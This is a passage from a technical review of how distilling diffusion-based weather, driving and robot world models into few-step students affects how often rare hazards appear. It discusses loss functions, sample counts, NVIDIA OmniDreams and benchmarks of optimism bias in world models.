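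This evidence doesn't cover events as rare as most serious hazards. A 25-member ensemble can't represent a probability between zero and 4%. The 12 start dates give 300 forecasts per model, which have about a 3% chance of including a given one-in-10,000 outcome. A typhoon that is rare in the climate record may also have been quite likely given the weather on 13 September, so predicting it well may not show that a model gives unlikely storms the right probability.

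A larger test looks feasible. Yang and colleagues timed one forecast step for 20 ensemble members on one GPU at 112 seconds for the teacher and 21 for the student. At those speeds, 10,000 ten-day runs would take about 310 GPU-hours for the teacher and 60 for the student. The teacher would produce a one-in-1,000 outcome roughly ten times, enough to notice if the student never produced it.

### Narrow ensembles without a teacher

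A narrow ensemble may have causes other than distillation. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares an undistilled diffusion model with a separate model trained directly on the CRPS, using ten members each. The diffusion ensemble was systematically underdispersed, while the spread of the CRPS-trained ensemble was closer to ideal for most variables. The diffusion model still produced sharper and more coherent storms, so someone choosing by spread alone might pick the model with worse storms.

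Stock and colleagues trained their one-step model, Swift, as a consistency model on ERA5, without a teacher model. They point out that the consistency loss doesn't account for forecast uncertainty, so it cannot ensure a calibrated ensemble. They therefore fine-tuned Swift on the CRPS over up to eight consecutive forecast steps, which would take far too much compute with a many-step sampler. Fine-tuning improved the ensemble spread at longer range but reduced it over the first four days, and the forecasts were still underdispersed. *Tyche* (2026), which introduces another one-step weather model, nonetheless describes Swift as the state of the art for very fast ensembles.

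Stock and colleagues use Hurricane Laura, which struck Louisiana in August 2020, as their example of extreme weather. They started 48 ensemble members five days before landfall, and several followed the observed track. As with Nanmadol, this is a single storm that the researchers picked afterwards.

Measuring error at high percentiles is a more systematic check. *GCD* (2026) describes distilling a 25-step model, which adds local detail to coarse climate simulations, into two 6-step students, one directly and one through a 12-step model. Their mean absolute errors in the 99th percentile were 1.2541 and 1.2523, so the route made little difference. The comparison left out the teacher, so it doesn't show how much of the extremes either student lost.

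*IPSL-AID* (2026) reports that an undistilled diffusion model on a similar task gave 2.45 millimetres of rain an hour at the 99.5th percentile, against 2.43 in the reference data. A plain neural network without diffusion gave 2.15. A student that had drifted towards average predictions would probably fall short in the same way, and comparing this percentile with the reference data would reveal the shortfall for outcomes as rare as one in 200.

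### Lower error, worse detection

*TailWeather* (Liu, Boy and Makkonen, September 2026) shows how far an average score and the detection of extremes can diverge. The researchers labelled four decades of ERA5 data for events that are extreme by local standards, such as days with wind above the local 98th percentile for the season. They then added a small correction network to finished forecasts from FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and trained it to give extra weight to places and days with intense events.

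By day 7 the correction had cut the root-mean-square error of surface wind by 30 to 55%, but detection of extremes became worse at every forecast range, for every hazard and in every test year. The largest drop was for extreme wind at day 1, at 0.45 on a rare-event index with a maximum of 1. The experiment did not involve distillation, but it is relevant because the average score improved greatly while the forecasts became less useful for extremes, even though the training had emphasised them.

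Liu and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possible cause is that the correction pulled uncertain forecasts towards the average. Suppose a normally distributed forecast has the right variability and no bias, but a correlation of only 0.5 with what happens. Halving every departure from the average lowers its error by 13%. It also makes forecasts above the 98th percentile rarer, from one day in 50 to about one in 50,000. Shrinking lowers the error of such a forecast by less than 30% at any positive correlation, so the network must have corrected other errors too.

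The labels also show that errors in the tails differ by hazard. Liu and colleagues found that six forecasting systems, including GenCast and FGN, tended to predict too few temperature extremes and too many extreme winds. A student that lost some of those extra winds in distillation would look better calibrated, but only because the loss happened to offset its teacher's bias.

Most of these events are fairly common, at 1 to 5% of all location-days for the daily hazards. But the top wind category covers only 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. With 351,848 land cells, a year would contain nearly 4,000 such location-days. Many would come from the same few storms, so they would be much weaker evidence than 4,000 separate events. Researchers could still count them in a teacher's and a student's forecasts to get a rough retention ratio for events far rarer than any in the image and video studies.

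### What developers of driving and robot models measure

Wang and colleagues write that researchers have evaluated the loss of diversity in few-step distillation much less systematically than fidelity and speed. The same is true for three recent world models for driving and robotics.

*HelloWorld* (2026) describes a driving model that generates seven camera views. Its inputs can include the car's path, a map and 3D boxes that mark other road users. The developers distilled a 20-step teacher into a four-step student, first by consistency distillation and then by distribution matching. They compared the models on 100 clips of 100 frames. With the first frame supplied, the results were:

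| Measure | Teacher | After consistency distillation | After distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera rotation error | 2.03° | 2.57° | 1.66° |
| Camera position error | 4.90 m | 2.86 m | 1.89 m |
| Disagreement between cameras | 4.18 pixels | 5.20 pixels | 3.51 pixels |
| Clips with substantial motion | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| Mean of six VBench scores | 0.775 | 0.758 | 0.791 |

The final student beat the teacher on all five measures, and denoising was ten times faster. But the first three measures test whether the model follows a prescribed path and keeps its views consistent, where any variation is an error. They don't test whether events the user didn't specify still occur at the right rate.

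The motion scores don't fit the expectation that mode-seeking suppresses movement. Without the first frame, the share of clips with substantial motion fell from 97% to 76% after consistency distillation, then rose to 100% after distribution matching. The student might also have stopped producing the occasional standstill, but only three clips in 100 lacked substantial motion before distillation, which is too few to tell.

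The developers requested the accidents and blocked roads in *HelloWorld* with text descriptions. When the user supplies the boxes, their layout largely determines any collisions too.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut a robot world model from 35 steps to 4. The student first learned to reproduce outputs from 10,000 teacher trajectories, then trained by distribution matching on its own rollouts. The paper writes this second loss as forward KL but gives the reverse KL gradient, so the earlier analysis of mode-seeking applies.

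Gao and colleagues compared one-minute rollouts with recordings frame by frame. The student's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better, was 13.1 decibels against the teacher's 14.1. Distillation raised the speed from 2.7 to 10.8 frames per second. PSNR is a poor guide to probabilities because it compares each rollout with the one future that happened. When the future is uncertain, a model that always shows the average of the possible futures has half the squared error of a model that samples them at the right frequencies. Halving the squared error raises PSNR by 3 decibels, three times the gap between the student and the teacher.

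Results from Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, suggest that this matters in practice. They built a four-step robot world model without distilling it from a teacher, by training at the same four noise levels that the sampler uses later. As a baseline they took a many-step model and ran it with fewer and fewer steps, without retraining:

| Model | Steps | PSNR (higher is better) | Perceptual error per frame (lower is better) | Video distance (lower is better) |
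|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 15.27 | 0.343 | 186.5 |
| Baseline | 16 | 15.52 | 0.331 | 190.2 |
| Baseline | 4 | 15.81 | 0.327 | 242.0 |
| Model trained for four steps | 4 | 16.79 | 0.293 | 203.8 |

The video distance compares the whole set of generated videos with the real ones. Cutting the baseline from 50 steps to 4 improved both of its frame-by-frame scores but worsened this distance by 30%. A developer who checked only the frame scores would have concluded that the simulator had improved. Training the model to generate video in four steps recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

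Jeon and colleagues also distilled a small student by distribution matching on a dataset of a robot arm pushing objects. Its pixel error was nearly the same as that of a 55-million-parameter teacher (0.0588 against 0.0587), but its video distance was higher (21.3 against 14.5). Jeon and colleagues caution against comparing the two models directly because the teacher generates all the frames of a clip together, while the student generates them in order.

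None of the three papers reports how often a defined hazard occurs in either a teacher or a student. The closest measure is the success rate of robot policies. In a test on 20 fruit-packing scenes, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real success rates. But the simulated rates were often higher, which they take as a sign that the model does not generate subtle failures accurately. A simulator can evidently rank policies almost perfectly and still show too few failures. This test appears to have used the model before distillation, so the shortfall probably comes from the teacher.

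Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 rollouts with eight policies, and the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard. A one-in-1,000 outcome would appear about four times in that many rollouts, but counting these cases reliably would be difficult because a vision-language model scored the rollouts. On about 100 rollouts, it scored roughly one point higher than human judges on a 0-to-5 scale, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. The simulator's errors also appeared mainly after the robot touched an object, which could then disintegrate or change shape, so a count of objects broken by the policy would include some of these errors.

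## Distillation methods designed to keep coverage

Several research groups have changed distribution matching so that few-step students keep more of their teachers' variety, but they have measured the results only on common outcomes. We therefore have to use a method's loss and the number of samples it trains on to infer whether it would preserve a one-in-a-million hazard.

### Changing the divergence

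*One-step Diffusion Models with $f$-Divergence Distribution Matching* introduces f-distill, which replaces reverse KL with other divergences of the form $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(p(x)/q(x))]$. Let $r = p(x_t)/q(x_t)$ be the ratio of the teacher's density to the student's at a noisy student sample. The gradient is then the DMD gradient with one extra factor:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,n}\left[\omega(r)\,\big(s_q(x_t)-s_p(x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right], \qquad \omega(r) = r^2 f''(r)$$

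The choice of divergence affects only the weight $\omega$. Before noise is added, a hazard with retention ratio $\rho$ has $r = 1/\rho$, so we can compute the weight each divergence gives a hazard that the student underproduces. The table shows this weight relative to the weight of a sample on which the two models agree, along with the recall reported for CIFAR-10. The teacher's recall was 0.63.

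| Divergence | $\omega(r)$ | Relative weight at $\rho$ = 0.1 | Relative weight at $\rho$ = 0.01 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Softened reverse KL | $1/(r+1)$ | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $r/(r+1)$ | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Squared Hellinger | $\sqrt r/4$ | 3.2 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Forward KL | $r$ | 10 | 100 | 0.62 |

If a student produces a hazard 100 times less often than it should, forward KL gives each instance 100 times the weight, so the hazard's total weight in training is the same as if the student produced it at the correct rate. Jensen–Shannon divergence at most doubles the weight of each instance.

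Softened reverse KL compares the teacher with an even mixture of teacher and student, and it weights underproduced hazards less than ordinary reverse KL does. Dropping a hazard of probability $h$ adds about $0.15h$ to the softened loss, compared with $h$ under reverse KL. Rescaling the two losses to agree on small errors raises the softened figure only to $0.61h$. *FVGen* (Teng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the softened loss to distil a video model that fills in missing camera views of a scene, arguing that it penalises dropped modes more than reverse KL does. Softening improved the model's FID from 21.05 to 20.54, but the paper did not measure coverage.

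Forward KL's large weights make training noisy. The weights depend on a density ratio that a discriminator has to estimate. In f-distill's text-to-image training, the discriminator was inaccurate early on, and the researchers had to normalise the weights to keep training stable. On 64-pixel ImageNet, forward KL had the same recall as reverse KL (0.65), compared with 0.66 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.68 for the teacher. Forward KL also does less to correct impossible outputs. If the student produces half-formed pedestrians 1,000 times as often as the teacher, each one gets a thousandth of the weight it would get under reverse KL.

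Every term still starts from a student sample, which is a problem for very rare hazards. A one-in-a-million hazard with a retention ratio of 0.01 appears on average once in 100 million student samples. The SDXL run described earlier used at most 2.56 million samples, so it had about a 2.5% chance of containing at least one instance to weight.

### Adding a consistency loss

Li and colleagues keep reverse KL and add a consistency loss, which trains on the teacher's videos instead of the student's:

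$$L = L_{\text{DMD}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{consistency}}$$

They trained for 2,500 steps at each weight and reported the best checkpoint:

| $\lambda$ | VBench | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.74 | 0.53 | 1.292 |
| 0.001 | 84.78 | 0.64 | 1.307 |
| 0.01 | 84.83 | 0.69 | 1.304 |
| 0.1 | 84.67 | 0.69 | 1.303 |
| 1 | 84.18 | 0.71 | 1.311 |

At the chosen weight of 0.01, the student reached about 41 more of the 256 teacher neighbourhoods than with distribution matching alone, and its VBench score was no worse. This is the clearest published gain in coverage for a fast video model. The student's coverage was still well below the 0.97 that an exact copy would score, and its diversity was slightly below the 1.319 it had before distribution matching began. The extra loss also requires a second teacher during training, because the consistency targets come from a teacher that generates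 frames in order and the DMD scores come from one that does not.

Li and colleagues also found a way to improve coverage that takes less compute. When the DMD teacher was the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, final coverage was 0.527 if the student had first been trained on that model's own videos, compared with 0.435 if it had first been trained on a smaller model's videos.

The rCM method of Zheng and colleagues instead puts the weight of 0.01 on distribution matching. The papers scale their losses differently, so the two recipes may not be opposites. The evidence for rCM's diversity is a visual comparison of five videos per prompt. Its 14-billion-parameter student scored 84.92 on VBench in four steps, against 83.58 for the teacher, but Zheng and colleagues caution that the student is not strictly better, particularly in diversity and physical consistency.

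An interactive world model has to generate video in order, a frame or a short chunk at a time. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-rCM*, a paper from Tsinghua University, UT Austin and NVIDIA, adapted rCM to this setting in three stages:

1. They retrain a video model to generate each chunk from the real frames before it.
2. They use consistency distillation to turn it into a few-step student, still with real frames as context.
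3. They train the student by distribution matching on its own rollouts, so that it learns to cope with its own mistakes.

They run the two distillation stages one after the other because training on both losses together tended to lower the best VBench score. They suspect the two teachers conflict, since one uses only past frames and the other uses the whole clip. Because the stages are separate, the last stage, where Li and colleagues saw coverage fall, has no consistency loss to protect coverage.

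The frame-by-frame student scored 84.63 on VBench using one step for each frame after the first, but the paper reports no measure of coverage or diversity. With four steps per frame, long training made the camera drift the same way across samples, for example by always rotating left, which suggests a loss of variety. The researchers expect this drift to disappear when actions control the camera.

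The method was also applied to Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's world model for robots and vehicles. In the driving demonstration, the same opening scene led to different futures when the car turned left, turned right or went straight. This shows that the fast model responds to the driver's actions, but sampling hazards depends on variety in what other road users do when the driver's action stays the same.

Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* that a single output cannot serve both a covering loss and a distribution-matching loss well, so they give each loss its own output layers on top of a shared network. But they generate videos only with the distribution-matching layers, so the covering loss can help preserve rare outcomes only through the shared network.

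### Training on samples the student misses

Data-Forcing Distillation, by Chen and colleagues, changes one line of the DMD code. In half of the updates, the teacher's score comes from a dataset video $y$ with the same prompt, instead of from the student's own video:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_q(x_t)-s_p(y_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

Chen and colleagues explain that this pulls the student towards modes it has missed. They report that 100 to 300 steps of this training restored diversity and removed over-saturated colours in students distilled from two video models. It works only as a finishing stage, because training did not converge when they used it from the start.

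The gain may have a different explanation, because a distribution's score averages to zero over its own samples. If the dataset videos follow the teacher's distribution and are otherwise unrelated to the student's samples, the teacher's score $s_p(y_t)$ cancels out on average. This leaves only the student's own score in those updates, which spreads the student's samples apart. Across all updates, the teacher's pull is halved.

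At any one noise level, the ideal student would then have a density proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. For two separate clusters of the same shape, this would raise a hazard's probability from one in 10,000 to roughly one in 100. Real training stops long before that point, and guidance and the choice of videos complicate the argument. But halving the teacher's pull would also offset some of guidance's effect, which is consistent with the improved colours. If this explanation is right, adding a collision clip to the dataset would not specifically teach the student to produce collisions.

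The videos are also a selected sample. The researchers sorted a public collection of one million videos, which they describe as generated by the 14-billion-parameter Wan model, into 1,000 clusters. They then picked clusters by hand for clear content, coherent motion and varied styles, and trained on sets of 20,000 and 30,000 videos. This selection could easily leave out rare accidents or change how often they appear.

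Kim and colleagues compare the student's samples with the teacher's directly. Their method, Sinkhorn DMD, adds an optimal-transport term to reverse KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\right] + w\,S(q,p)$$

The Sinkhorn divergence $S$ approximates how far the student's samples must move to match the teacher's, measured by squared distance. The algorithm matches a batch of student samples to a batch of teacher samples. It then moves each student sample towards a weighted average of its matches and away from a similar average computed within the student's batch.

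Unlike reverse KL, this term can restore a hazard that the student never produces. It matches every teacher sample to a student sample, so if the teacher batch includes a pedestrian stepping out, it pulls some student clip of an empty road towards that outcome. The exact transport cost of a missing hazard is proportional to $hD^2$, where $h$ is the hazard's probability and $D$ is its distance from ordinary outcomes. As the hazard gets rarer, this cost falls more slowly than the $h^2D$ penalty of the energy-distance weather student.

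However, the final version of the method probably loses much of this advantage. Estimates from small batches are noisy and can disturb samples that are already good, so Kim and colleagues apply the transport term mainly to student samples that a discriminator rates as poorly supported by the teacher. A clip of an empty road looks normal, so the term would usually leave it unchanged. The restriction therefore helps repair strange outputs but makes the term less able to turn ordinary outcomes into the hazards that the student is missing.

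Kim and colleagues report that their two- to four-step image and video students beat DMD2 on every diversity measure they used. Their method needs teacher samples as well as teacher scores, and larger batches take more compute. In a batch of 64 teacher samples, a one-in-a-million hazard would turn up about once in 15,600 batches. It would then make up a sixty-fourth of the batch, so that update would push the student strongly towards the hazard, and thousands of updates without it would follow.

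### Correcting only the first step

Tang and colleagues traced most of the lost variety in a four-step image student to its first step. Their repair, ReSeed, leaves the finished student unchanged and adds small learned constants to the outputs of its transformer blocks during that step. It trains the constants by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,c}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|v_{\text{student}}(z,c)-\bar v_{\text{teacher}}(z,c)\big\|^2\right]$$

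where $\bar v_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's average velocity over the part of the path that the student covers in its first step, and $d$ is the number of values in the compressed image. The repair needs some training, but sampling takes no extra steps and no longer involves the teacher.

Tang and colleagues trained 233,472 parameters, equal to 0.002% of the model's size, for a student distilled from FLUX.1-dev, using 8,000 pairs of prompts and starting noises. Diversity rose by 48%, and the FID improved from 40.2 to 34.7. On SD3-Medium, diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.294, but two scores that predict human preference fell by 0.7% and 1.5%.

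The SD3-Medium teacher's diversity is only 0.269, so the repaired student is more diverse than its teacher. That may not matter to someone who wants varied pictures, but a simulator whose outcomes vary more than its teacher's may produce some hazards too often. Like the consistency loss, this loss barely changes when the student errs only on the few starting noises that lead to a rare hazard. The repair also leaves the last three steps unchanged, so it cannot restore a pedestrian that those steps can no longer draw.

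### How many hazards the training samples contain

If a hazard has probability $h$, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ independent samples is $1-(1-h)^N$. For a one-in-a-million hazard and 100,000 samples, that chance is about 10%. The table applies the formula to the published training runs, assuming their samples contain hazards at the teacher's rate.

| Method and samples | Number | Expected one-in-10,000 hazards | Chance of any one-in-a-million hazard |
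|---|---|---|---|
| ReSeed, prompt and noise pairs | 8,000 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Joint DMD and consistency, teacher videos | 25,000 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Data-Forcing, larger video set | 30,000 | 3 | 3% |
| Causal-rCM, student rollouts in a 3,000-step final stage | at most 192,000 | 19 | 17% |

Networks can generalise, so a student may still generate a hazard that is missing from its training samples. A consistency student that learns the teacher's path accurately for ordinary clips may also reproduce it accurately for noise vectors it has never seen. But without an example of the hazard, the loss can't measure whether it did. Training repeatedly on the same 25,000 videos doesn't help with hazards that none of them contains.

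### Oversampling hazards

The obvious remedy is to include hazards far more often than they occur and give each one a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose hazards make up a share $a$ of the training samples instead of their true share $h$. Each hazard gets the weight $h/a$ and each ordinary sample the weight $(1-h)/(1-a)$, so the average loss stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = a\,\frac{h}{a}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid A] + (1-a)\,\frac{1-h}{1-a}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid \text{not } A]$$

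If a one-in-a-million hazard is oversampled to make up 10% of 100,000 training samples, about 10,000 samples contain the hazard, and each gets a weight of 0.00001 to correct for the oversampling. If all hazards have a similar loss, this reduces the typical sampling error in their total contribution to the training loss from about 316% of that contribution to about 1%.

The teacher would take ten billion rollouts to produce 10,000 hazards by itself. Developers could instead use recorded incidents or prescribe the hazard as an input, but prescribed collisions may be less varied than spontaneous ones. The weights also require an estimate of $h$, and any error in it carries over to the student. If the estimate is ten times too low, the training target contains a tenth of the hazards it should.

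Weighting the hazards back to their true frequency also means that dropping them still barely raises the student's loss, although the training signal is much less noisy. Leaving out the weights would strengthen the signal, but a loss that compares distributions would then train the student to produce the hazard in 10% of rollouts.

Developers can oversample without weights and still keep the right target in two ways. One is to choose more dangerous starting states. A world model should match its teacher separately for each combination of past frames and action, so a developer can train more often on left turns past parked vans without changing the target probability that a pedestrian steps out during each turn. If a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 100 such turns, 100,000 turns would contain about 1,000 examples.

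The other option, already noted for consistency distillation, is to show hazard clips more often. Repeating them would help mainly at low noise, because at high noise little of the pedestrian remains and the teacher's path from that point will probably end in an ordinary scene. A developer could run the teacher's path equation backwards from the clip to find the starting noise that does lead to the pedestrian, then train the student on that noise. This takes one slow run per clip instead of the million or so needed to find the hazard by chance, although numerical errors and strong guidance can make the reversed path inaccurate.

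None of the methods described here oversamples hazards and then reweights them to their true frequency, though developers may have tried this elsewhere. The closest is f-distill, which weights samples based on how much the student underproduces an outcome, but it can weight only samples the student already generates. Data-Forcing trains on selected videos, but its published update has no weights to correct for the selection.

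## Hazards lost before and after distillation

A hazard may become rarer before distillation begins. Developers choose the recordings, train a slow model on them, distil it and then make further changes for speed. Each step can alter how often the hazard appears. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes all these steps for a driving simulator.

### From driving logs to a training set

NVIDIA took Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a general video model, and trained it further on 3 million 20-second clips from driving logs, then on 1.14 million clips with more accurate maps and labels. If a hazard appeared in one clip in 10,000, the first set would contain about 300 examples of it and the second about 114. If it appeared in one clip in a million, the first set would contain about three examples and the second about one.

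Before training, the developers discarded clips with uncertain labels or unreliable sensor data, such as jumps in the car's recorded path. They also used a vision-language model to remove footage with visual artefacts. A crash could plausibly cause both a jump in the path and uncertain labels, so these filters may remove crashes more often than ordinary driving. The paper does not report how many incidents the filters removed.

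Other steps worked in the opposite direction. The developers thinned out repetitive clips, such as straight motorway driving. They also searched for clips of conditions under-represented in ordinary driving, including rare weather, construction zones and complex interactions between road users, and gave them extra weight.

As in distillation, giving extra weight to clips with dangerous openings does not change the probabilities of what follows, but giving extra weight to clips because they end in a collision makes the model overestimate how often similar openings lead to one. If one clip in 10,000 ends in a collision and each of those clips counts 20 times, collisions make up about one in 500 of the weighted clips.

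### Self Forcing

NVIDIA next converted the model to generate frames in order, then distilled it to two steps with Self Forcing (Huang et al., 2025), which applies distribution matching to videos that the student generates from its own earlier frames.

The method addresses a mismatch between training and use. In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each chunk of video from the real frames before it. In use, it continues from its own imperfect frames, so its errors build up. Diffusion Forcing, which NVIDIA used in the preceding stage, adds noise to the real frames, but *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that this only partly removes the mismatch.

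*Connected Self Forcing* (2026) writes the generation of chunk $i$ as

$$\hat x_i = G_\theta(z_i;\,\mathrm{sg}(C_{<i}),\,c) \qquad C_i = G_\theta^{\mathrm{KV}}(\hat x_i;\,\mathrm{sg}(C_{<i}),\,c)$$

Here $z_i$ is starting noise, $c$ is the condition and $C_{<i}$ is a memory of the chunks generated so far. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats this memory as fixed. Each update has four steps:

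1. The student generates a chunk from noise, using its memory of the previous chunks.
2. A further pass through the network adds the finished chunk to the memory, and the student generates the next one.
3. When the clip is complete, the algorithm computes the distribution matching loss on the whole clip.
4. To save computer memory, the algorithm sends the gradient back through only one randomly chosen denoising step.

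*Solaris* (2026), a paper on a multiplayer Minecraft world model, explains how the original implementation handles the fourth step. The implementation stops denoising each frame at a random noise level and uses the student's estimate of the clean frame at that point, so every noise level gets some training over many updates.

Self Forcing shares the weakness of reverse KL because every gradient still comes from a video the student generated. Using the student's own history may add to the problem. Teacher forcing can train a model to continue real footage in which a car has begun to drift across the centre line, even if the model would never generate such a drift. Self Forcing trains it on that continuation only if the model generates the drift or its inputs supply one. A student that stops generating the warning signs of an accident therefore gets less training in generating the accident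 itself.

Fixing the memory also prevents the loss on one chunk from adjusting earlier chunks through the memory. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in chunk ten only if chunk three showed them approaching the kerb. Chunk three gets its own correction, which can take later frames into account because the teacher scores the whole clip at once, but that correction does not account for how changing chunk three would change chunk ten.

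The distillation stage used 58,000 videos, which the developers selected for high quality and difficult city conditions such as dense traffic, varied lighting and complex roads. Since the loss does not train the student to copy frames, the videos presumably mainly supply opening frames, maps and prompts. Selecting busy streets probably adds dangerous starting situations, but selecting for image quality might exclude footage with the glare and spray that make hazards hard to see.

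Distilled models still produce less realistic video late in long rollouts. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, continuing the distillation with a teacher that sees longer clips reduced the video distance for the last five seconds of a 20-second rollout from 409 to 268. The distance for the first five seconds was only 96, so a hazard that takes 15 seconds to develop appears in the least realistic part of the video.

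### Which hazards the video model controls

At every step, the surrounding simulator sends OmniDreams a map with lane lines and a 3D box for each known vehicle, pedestrian or other road user. The paths of the boxes come from recordings or from a separate traffic model. Hazards that depend on those paths are prescribed, so distillation can do little to make them rarer, but it can affect anything that the boxes leave open:

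| Hazard | What determines whether it occurs | Could distillation make it rarer? |
|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | The path of its box | Hardly |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | The pedestrian's box | Hardly |
| A pedestrian in dark clothes is almost invisible at night | Mostly the video model | Yes |
| A cyclist wobbles or looks the wrong way | The video model, within the limits of the box | Yes |
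| Debris without a box blows across the road | The video model | Yes |

The second row assumes that the simulator includes a box for the pedestrian. If it doesn't, OmniDreams will probably leave the road empty, because its training clips came with boxes for the pedestrians that the labelling software detected. The error then comes from the traffic model.

The appearance hazards in the third row are easy to overlook, because losing them could improve a quality score. An off-the-shelf detector located vehicles more accurately in the distilled model's footage than in its teacher's (0.400 against 0.378). The distilled model may render vehicles better, but it may also render fewer hard-to-see vehicles, such as those that are dark, dirty or half hidden. Running the detector on real footage of the same scenes would help to separate these explanations, since a faithful simulator's footage should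 be about as hard for the detector as the real footage.

Waymo gives its engineers similar control over its world model, which builds on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3. They can write prompts and set the scene's layout, the car's actions and the behaviour of other road users. The published examples include a reckless driver leaving the road and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Waymo argues that Genie 3's broad training lets the world model generate situations Waymo's fleet has never encountered. This training could add kinds of hazard missing from driving logs, although general video is a poor guide to how often they happen on the road.

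Waymo also has a more efficient variant, which it says can simulate longer scenes with far less compute while staying highly realistic. Waymo doesn't explain how the variant works. It could be distilled, but it could also be a smaller network or process past frames with less compute, so its videos are not evidence about distillation.

### What NVIDIA measured

The OmniDreams paper's section on long-tail coverage describes two ways to obtain rare scenes. The first is to edit the inputs. The developers took a single scene and changed the weather, time of day and layout of road users, while the road and distant background stayed visually stable.

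The second is further training for events that the paper describes as too rare to emerge from natural sampling. Inserting an unusual object into the opening frame often produced artefacts, because the map contained no box for it. The developers therefore trained a variant with some of the boxes for moving road users randomly removed, so the model had to infer from the footage where those road users would go. In the published example, an inserted object moves plausibly without a prescribed path.

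The evidence in that section is a set of example images, with no hazard rates and no comparison between the distilled model and its teacher. NVIDIA's statement that generative simulation "expands coverage of long-tail events" is reasonable as a description of what engineers can request. The variant with missing boxes would suit a test of sampled hazards, because the model has to choose how the object moves. Developers could run it many times from the same starting frame and count how often the object enters the car's path.

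The main quantitative test of OmniDreams as a simulator compared four driving policies in 501 scenes of 20 seconds each. The developers changed only the source of the camera images, using either OmniDreams or NuRec, which reconstructs a scene from its original recording. Both ranked the policies in the same order by total incidents. Chance would produce the same order about one time in 24, so the result modestly supports using OmniDreams to compare policies.

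The test has little bearing on rare hazards. The traffic and physics were the same in both simulators, and incidents counted only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path. In 501 rollouts, a one-in-10,000 outcome would appear 0.05 times on average. The comparison with NuRec also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

A direct comparison with the teacher would have to fix the car's actions in advance, because the teacher generates all the frames of a clip at once and a policy can't react to each new one. The intermediate many-step model generates frames in order, but its video distance is worse (31.7, against 26.8 for the teacher and 24.8 for the student), so using it as the reference could give a different retention ratio.

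### Other changes for speed

OmniDreams also switches to a lighter decoder to turn the network's compressed output into images, and its real-time speed depends on this switch. With the lighter decoder, the student's video distance rises from 24.8 to 45.4, and its vehicle detection score falls from 0.400 to 0.376. The student had beaten its teacher on these measures using the original, slower decoder. A lighter decoder is unlikely to remove a pedestrian standing near the car, but it could blur a distant one or a small piece of debris.

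The limited memory may matter more for sampled hazards. At each step, the single-camera model has direct access only to the opening frame and the most recent 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds. If an animal without a box disappears behind a truck for two seconds, the model may not bring it back. A road user with a box would return because the simulator keeps tracking it.

### Predicted success after actions that fail

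World models can also miss failures without any distillation. *Optimism bias* is the tendency to show success after an action that in fact fails. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, define it as

$$\mathrm{OB} = \Pr[\text{the rollout shows success}\mid \text{the action really fails}]$$

They altered successful robot actions in six ways, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early, and checked whether the predicted video showed the resulting failure. Since the real outcome is failure in every case, the share of failures that appear in the video, $1-\mathrm{OB}$, is the model's probability of failure divided by the real one. It therefore directly estimates $p(A)/r(A)$, the factor by which a teacher under- or overproduces a hazard.

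The researchers tested 12 configurations, which they did not select for having been distilled. The table gives six of them:

| Model | Tasks completed with correct actions | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, after further training | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same, after further training | 92% | 12.8% |
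| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 58% | 87.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9% |

The further training used successful demonstrations from a humanoid robot. In the smaller model, it greatly improved performance on correct actions but halved the share of failures preserved. Part of that fall may reflect greater competence, since a model that can barely complete a task will sometimes show failure only because it cannot show success. This may also explain Wan 2.1's high score, as its videos in a pilot study were often too poor to show a recognisable success.

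Eleven of the 12 scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. If so, the smaller DreamDojo went from 19 preserved failures to 9. With so few cases, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the loss is large. These failures were not rare once the action was taken, so a model can miss even an outcome that should be almost certain.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found the same problem in predicted values, a model's scores for how well an action will turn out. They changed the actions in successful demonstrations partway through, ran the altered versions in a simulator and kept 484 confirmed failures. Their main model gave about 80% of these failures a value above 0.5, the threshold for predicting success. It ranked a random success above a random failure only half the time, so its values were almost useless for predicting whether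 an action would work.

The researchers then retrained the model on altered demonstrations, including 242 that failed and 580 that still succeeded. Across four training runs, the share of failures scored as successes fell to between 30% and 43%. In the main run, the model ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time, but the share of successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

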